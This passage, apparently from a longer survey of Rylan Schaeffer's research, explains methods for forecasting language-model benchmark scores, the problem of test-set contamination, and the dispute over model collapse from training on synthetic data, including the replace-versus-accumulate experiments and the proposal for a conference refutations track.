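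On synthetic data, where the team knew the true exponent, the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. On the real mathematics data, the two methods agreed closely when both used every available attempt, which is reassuring but doesn't test whether the new method needs less compute. The method also relies on an assumed shape for the distribution where there is least data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that it works well even if that assumption is somewhat wrong. But if some problems are impossible, for instance because the answer key is wrong, the failure rate will level off and the power law will break down.

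The hard problems also matter for safety testing, because someone who can make 10,000 attempts at a task with a success rate of 0.001 per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once.

### Predicting a larger model's mathematics scores

The repeated-attempts paper is about giving one model more tries. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, a paper that the ICLR 2026 conference accepted, asked whether small models' pass rates can predict a larger model's. They again used Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and gave them 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They compared three formulas:

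- From compute C: −log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α
- From parameters N and training tokens D: −log(pass@k) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ
- From reference solutions: −log(pass@k) = E + K(−log G)^κ, where G is the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's own worked solutions

The constants differ between formulas and depend on the number of attempts. E is the part of the failure that remains however large the model gets.

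The team then held out the results of the model trained with the most compute, which has 12 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and predicted them from models trained with less. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only if some of those models used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts per problem needed models with about a thirtieth. With models that close to the target, the error for up to 100 attempts was around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 2%, a forecast with that error would be about 1.4% or 3.0%.

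The formula based on reference solutions looked more stable. On GSM8K its constants hardly changed even when the team fitted them to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, though on MATH its exponent was stable over a range of only about a hundredfold. Its predictions were no better overall, since they were slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many. The formula also takes G as an input, so someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet would first have to forecast G. Nobody has explained why the probability of one particular worked solution should track the pass rate so closely when most problems have many valid solutions.

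Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the compute formula follows from the formula with parameters and tokens if the developer always splits compute optimally between the two. E should then be the same in both formulas, but the fitted values for a single attempt at GSM8K differ: about 2 in the compute formula and 3.87 in the other. An E of 2 limits the pass rate to about 14% no matter how much compute is used, and an E of 3.87 limits it to 2%. Later models from other developers solve nearly all of GSM8K, so at most these ceilings apply to scaling up Pythia's own training method. With 100 or more attempts, the ceiling in the compute formula practically disappears on GSM8K, but on MATH it is still about 64% after 10,000 attempts.

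The team acknowledges that the study's main limitation is its use of a single model family, Pythia. They knew of no other public family with enough checkpoints, a wide enough range of compute and a published token count for each checkpoint. Pythia's models are small and old by 2026 standards, and they were not trained to reason at length before answering.

### Fewer test questions

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, a paper that Schaeffer co-wrote, borrow a method from the designers of school exams. Item response theory gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z. The chance of a correct answer is

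1/(1 + e^(−d(θ − z))),

where d measures how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. If d is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. In the team's data, ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A forecaster can extend that line and convert the result back into a score.

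In their main test, Truong and colleagues tried to predict which of 25 mixtures of training text would give the best model with 1 billion parameters. The test used 6,612 checkpoints of models trained on these mixtures. They used five of the mixtures to estimate how difficult each question was, and then needed only 50 questions per benchmark for the rest. They judged the forecasts by whether they ranked pairs of mixtures correctly, which is easier than predicting scores. Their method did as well as the best conventional one on MMLU and both ARC tests, and better on four other benchmarks. They found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions are too similar in difficulty to tell models apart.

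The method reduces the number of test questions, but a researcher still has to train the small models, although Stanford HAI said in May 2026 that the method "reduces training demands significantly" and cuts computing by as much as 99%. The paper gives the cut in questions as 99.9%, but 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks makes 500 out of 37,682, a cut of 98.7%. The method works only on established benchmarks, because it needs earlier models' answers to estimate how difficult the questions are.

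A smaller experiment tested repeated attempts with 12 models, including Qwen3-32B, which is far stronger than any Pythia model. With 50 attempts per question, the new method predicted pass@k more accurately than the conventional one for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. However, Truong and colleagues left out questions with extremely low success rates because they don't help distinguish between models. Those questions determine how fast failures fall when k is large, according to the theorem in the repeated-attempts paper. The team calls this part of the evidence preliminary.

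### Models that keep learning after pretraining

Most of these forecasts deal with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

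In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, began a debate with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and base safety standards on it. He also published the losses of OpenAI's own models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. These are trends over time, so the change doesn't contradict the scaling laws, but someone who extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong about 2026.

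Loss is also a weak guide to which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He attributed most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who commented on the graph of these losses, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Yudkowsky's point is close to Tianshi Li's objection to the mirage paper, but concerns the most advanced models.

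In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the progress that loss doesn't capture. He estimated that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as frontier capability, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a formula that converts loss into a benchmark score will go out of date even if it was accurate when fitted.

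Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, try to account for later training in the forecast. They use thousands of evaluations to estimate the score that the better models reach at each level of pretraining compute, then check whether those scores change as training methods improve. This is probably more useful to someone planning for risks than a curve through the average model, but it can't show in advance how much the next training method will change the scores.

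### What the scores measure

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score may not predict how people will rate the model. In February 2025 Schaeffer and several co-authors released a study on using benchmark scores to predict human evaluations of language models. Reliable predictions would spare developers many expensive human evaluations. A forecaster who starts from compute would have to predict the benchmark score and then use it to predict human ratings, and each step adds error.

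Scores can also rise when test questions leak into the training data. Suppose a model gets 50% of new questions right and 95% of those it saw in training. If a tenth of the benchmark has leaked, its score is 54.5%, and a forecaster may mistake the extra 4.5 points for an effect of scale. Schaeffer satirized this problem in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023), which reports perfect benchmark scores for a model trained on the benchmarks.

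Schaeffer has since studied contamination seriously. In January 2024 he and his co-authors deliberately contaminated training data, and found U-shaped effects as well as flaws in existing methods of detecting contamination. A December 2025 workshop paper addresses why leaks can have a large effect in some cases and a negligible one in others. In January 2026 the group released measurements for tests in which the model writes out its answer, the kind used in the mathematics forecasts. Zhang and colleagues also look for signs of contamination in mathematics scores, since a leak could move their boundary without any improvement in the models' reasoning.

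## The dispute over model collapse and the case for publishing refutations, 2024 to 2026

AI companies train models on text from the web, and a growing share of it is synthetic data, meaning text generated by a model. If each new model learns from its predecessors' mistakes, quality might fall with every generation, an outcome known as model collapse. Since 2024, Schaeffer and his co-authors have argued that the worst versions of this are unlikely because developers keep their old data.

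### Training on a predecessor's output

The best-known warning about model collapse appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* a year later. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argued in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that indiscriminate training on generated data causes irreversible defects. The model first loses rare material, which they call early collapse. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

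They started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For every 64-token passage in the training set, the model wrote the next 64 tokens, and the next model trained on these continuations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

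Rare material disappears because every training set is a finite sample. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a model's output, and the next model trains on 1,000 words of that output. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and a model that learns only from this sample can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if this kind of sampling continues long enough, only one item is left. They also proved that if a researcher fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to a fixed number of points, draws new points from it and repeats, the variance shrinks to zero.

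Both proofs assume that each model trains only on its predecessor's output. A misprinted symbol in the *Nature* paper obscured this until Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed it in *Author Correction*. Yet according to the caption of the paper's diagram of the process, new data is added to the old, as happens on the internet.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much it matters whether new synthetic data replace the old training data ("replace") or are added to all the earlier data ("accumulate"). They trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size.

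| Model | Loss of the first model | Fourth model, accumulate | Fourth model, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacing the data raised the loss on real text for every model, and accumulating it lowered the loss slightly. But the fourth model had four times as much data under accumulation, which could explain the difference. To check, the team trained the smallest model on equally large sets of only new synthetic stories. Its loss still rose, to 2.18, so the older data helped for reasons other than quantity.

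The method used to choose words also affects the results. When the team made the smallest model favour likely words more strongly, its loss under replacement reached 9.85 after ten rounds, compared with 2.91 at the normal setting. Shumailov and colleagues had used beam search, which also looks for highly probable text, so their method may have sped up the loss of variety. They tried penalising repeated phrases, but this made the later models worse.

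Gerstgrasser and colleagues got similar results for a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Replacement raised its error, mostly in the first synthetic round, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds. The exception was an image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces. It ended up generating essentially one face under replacement. Its error also rose under accumulation, though much more slowly, and the generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. The team also cites an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which an image model deteriorated quickly even with accumulation, apparently only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as all the existing data.

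### Why old data limit the error

Linear regression shows why the two methods differ. A researcher fits a linear formula to T noisy data points with d input variables, uses the formula to generate T new outputs, adds fresh noise and fits again. The first fit has an expected error of

σ²d/(T − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 10 variables, 111 points and a variance of 1, this is 0.1. Call this amount one unit.

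Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had proved that with replacement, each round adds another whole unit of error, because no earlier data dilutes the new noise. With accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise moves the fitted formula only 1/i as far. The error is the square of that shift, so round i adds 1/i² units. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

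Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe also pointed out to Gerstgrasser and colleagues an intermediate case, in which the researcher discards the old data but generates i times as many new points in round i. The larger sample averages out more of the noise, so round i adds 1/i of a unit, and the total grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
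|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved that, for a broad class of models, purely synthetic training can avoid unlimited error only if the training set grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and faster still if the fitting method is biased. If the set doubles every round, for example, the expected squared error of an estimated average never exceeds twice its value with the original data, but after ten doublings the set is about a thousand times as large.

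### A fixed training budget

Accumulating data also takes more compute with each new model, because each trains on more data than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the dataset keeps growing but the training budget stays fixed.

Kazdan and colleagues first compared replacement and accumulation in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used or that closely resembled theirs. In the first, they repeatedly fitted bell curves. They proved that with accumulation the variance no longer shrinks to zero but settles on average at about 98% of its original value with 100 points per round, and at about 84% with ten. In the second, they used kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump at each data point and adds the bumps together. Here the error can rise slowly even with accumulation, unless the researcher chooses the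 width of the bumps carefully. In the third, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of requests and answers. The models got worse with replacement but not with accumulation. This extends the earlier result to much larger language models, though only for fine-tuning.

For the fixed budget, they kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of constant size. If every round adds the same amount of data, only about a tenth of the tenth model's sample is real. They tested this in the same three settings and two more, linear regression and training on TinyStories. The error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. When Schaeffer and his co-authors reviewed the subject in 2025, nobody had proved that it must level off.

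A separate experiment by Kazdan and colleagues was less favourable to synthetic data. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic answers. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones helped, and about 1,024 was the best number to add. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always hurt. A purely real set did better than mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples. A developer with plenty of human text may therefore do better to remove synthetic text than to let it accumulate. Unlike companies, Kazdan and colleagues did not filter the synthetic answers for quality, and filtered answers might have done less harm.

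### Whether more data still help

An error that stays bounded may still be much higher than it needed to be. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied regression on a mixture in which a constant share p of the data is synthetic and the synthetic data differ systematically from the real data. As the training set grows, the extra error approaches

p² × (the mismatch between synthetic and real data).

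Any constant share of synthetic data creates a floor below which more data can't reduce the error. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore say that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets stop helping. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with a figure of 0.1%, but neither number is a threshold.

The height of the floor matters more. By this formula, a 1% share of synthetic data causes one ten-thousandth of the error that purely synthetic data would, probably too little for a developer to notice. A 50% share causes a quarter of it. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models degrade more when the mismatch is large, although in theory this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. They report that experiments with GPT-2 models on short stories agree with the theory.

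This fits the accumulation result better than the papers' titles suggest. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the regression error is 1.63 units, compared with about 0.01 if all 100 batches had been real. The 99 synthetic batches leave the estimate a little worse than the first real batch did alone. So accumulation prevents runaway error in this model, but it doesn't provide the benefit of new human data. Companies that hope to overcome a shortage of human text by generating text would have to select or correct the output.

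### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under three of them, collapse means that average error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. A fourth is a worse scaling law. Under the other four, the variety of the model's output shrinks towards nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things unlike anything in the real data.

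Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same figure because they defined collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues had trained a series of image generators on accumulating data, and a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Because it had stopped rising, Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that accumulation avoids collapse. Their own regression result is ambiguous in the same way, since the error settles 64% above its starting value.

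Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment is also hard to classify. According to the position paper, the models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose at first, then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Quality clearly fell, but perplexity did not grow without limit. Shumailov and colleagues called this collapse partly because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced.

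The position paper also re-examines their theorem about bell curves, which measures error by the squared Wasserstein distance between the original curve and the latest one. In one dimension this is

(μ_t − μ_0)² + (σ_t − σ_0)²,

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and t the number of rounds. Each new sample's average misses the previous mean slightly, and the misses add up. With n points per round, the expected value of the first term is tσ_0²/n, which grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the expected error diverges because the mean drifts, and that the loss of rare data is not the cause.

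They mistakenly write that the second term, in its general form for many dimensions, goes to zero. As σ_t shrinks to zero, the term approaches σ_0², the variance of the original data. The conclusion still holds because the term's expected value never exceeds 2σ_0².

But the expected error is a poor guide to what usually happens. Xu and colleagues studied a bell curve with a known mean, where the researcher re-estimates the variance each round. The expected squared error of the variance grows without limit, yet the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches one. A few runs with enormous variances dominate the average, while almost all the others lose their variety. The drifting mean behaves similarly, because new samples hardly move it once the variance is near zero. A single series of such models would most likely lose its variety, and its mean would settle down. The example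 therefore supports the position paper's point about definitions, but it also makes lost variety look like the more serious problem.

### Losing rare data

Schaeffer and colleagues predict that accumulating synthetic data won't cause a catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error, but they accept that rare data and some categories "will be lost, but how many and how quickly is unclear". They also think that scaling laws may change. Like Shumailov and colleagues, they warn that marginalised groups could suffer most, because data about them are often rare.

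The position paper's most reassuring calculation does not apply to rare data. If each model only copies the frequencies in its predecessor's output, the number of rounds before a single item remains is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues say that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so a huge dataset does little to preserve a word that appears in it only a few times.

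Both calculations assume that synthetic text replaces the old data. Keeping the old data should help because the rare words stay in the collection, but a model may still produce them less and less often as synthetic text accumulates. The missing glasses in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' images look like an example, although that model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, researchers have connected accumulation only to average error. Their case against catastrophic collapse is therefore much stronger than any case that accumulation protects rare data.

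The two sides hardly disagree about the remedy. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that developers must preserve access to the original data and keep obtaining new data that language models did not write. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already collected human text written before AI output became widespread. This answers the worry for those companies but not for newcomers, and Shumailov and colleagues had warned of this "first mover advantage".

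Real models also learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with arrows from each model to those that train on its output. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than the same amount of natural data would give. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and in their example so does a second model that learns from the first, even though the second also learns from a reliable source. The error stays under control if information from a reliable source reaches every model in the network, directly or through other models.

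Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided the training text among the models in a group, then repeatedly pooled the models' output and divided it again. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but over ten rounds groups of four had the best average performance. Larger models deteriorated more when there were only one or two in the group. Variety among models still helped when the team mixed in 10% real text each round. These experiments replaced most or all of the data, so they probably exaggerate how quickly models decline, but they suggest that a web filled by a few similar chatbots would be a worse source of training data than one with many different authors.

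### A place for refutations

In the model-collapse papers, Schaeffer continued to challenge published claims, as he had first done in the grid-cell critique and the mirage paper. In June 2025 he, Joshua Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch released *Turning Down the Heat*, a critical analysis of min-p sampling and its claimed benefits for generated text. When a model chooses its next token, min-p excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 0.6, the cutoff is 0.06. If the model is less certain and the top token's probability is only 0.05, the cutoff falls to 0.005 and many more tokens remain available.

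The same month, Schaeffer and a group that included Kazdan and Matthias Gerstgrasser proposed that machine learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. The collapse dispute shows why one might be useful. *Nature*'s correction fixed a symbol, but the argument over whether developers would ever discard their old data took place in separate papers that a reader of the original could easily miss. A track would give such replies peer review and a recognised place to appear.

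A refutations track would also have to deal with cases like Alemohammad and colleagues' figure, where the critics accepted the data but disagreed about what to call the result. Reviewers would need to separate errors from differences of definition, and the original authors should have a chance to respond. The track could also publish critiques of Schaeffer's own papers, such as Du and colleagues' argument that most of the LaMDA models in the mirage paper's comparison scored no better than chance.
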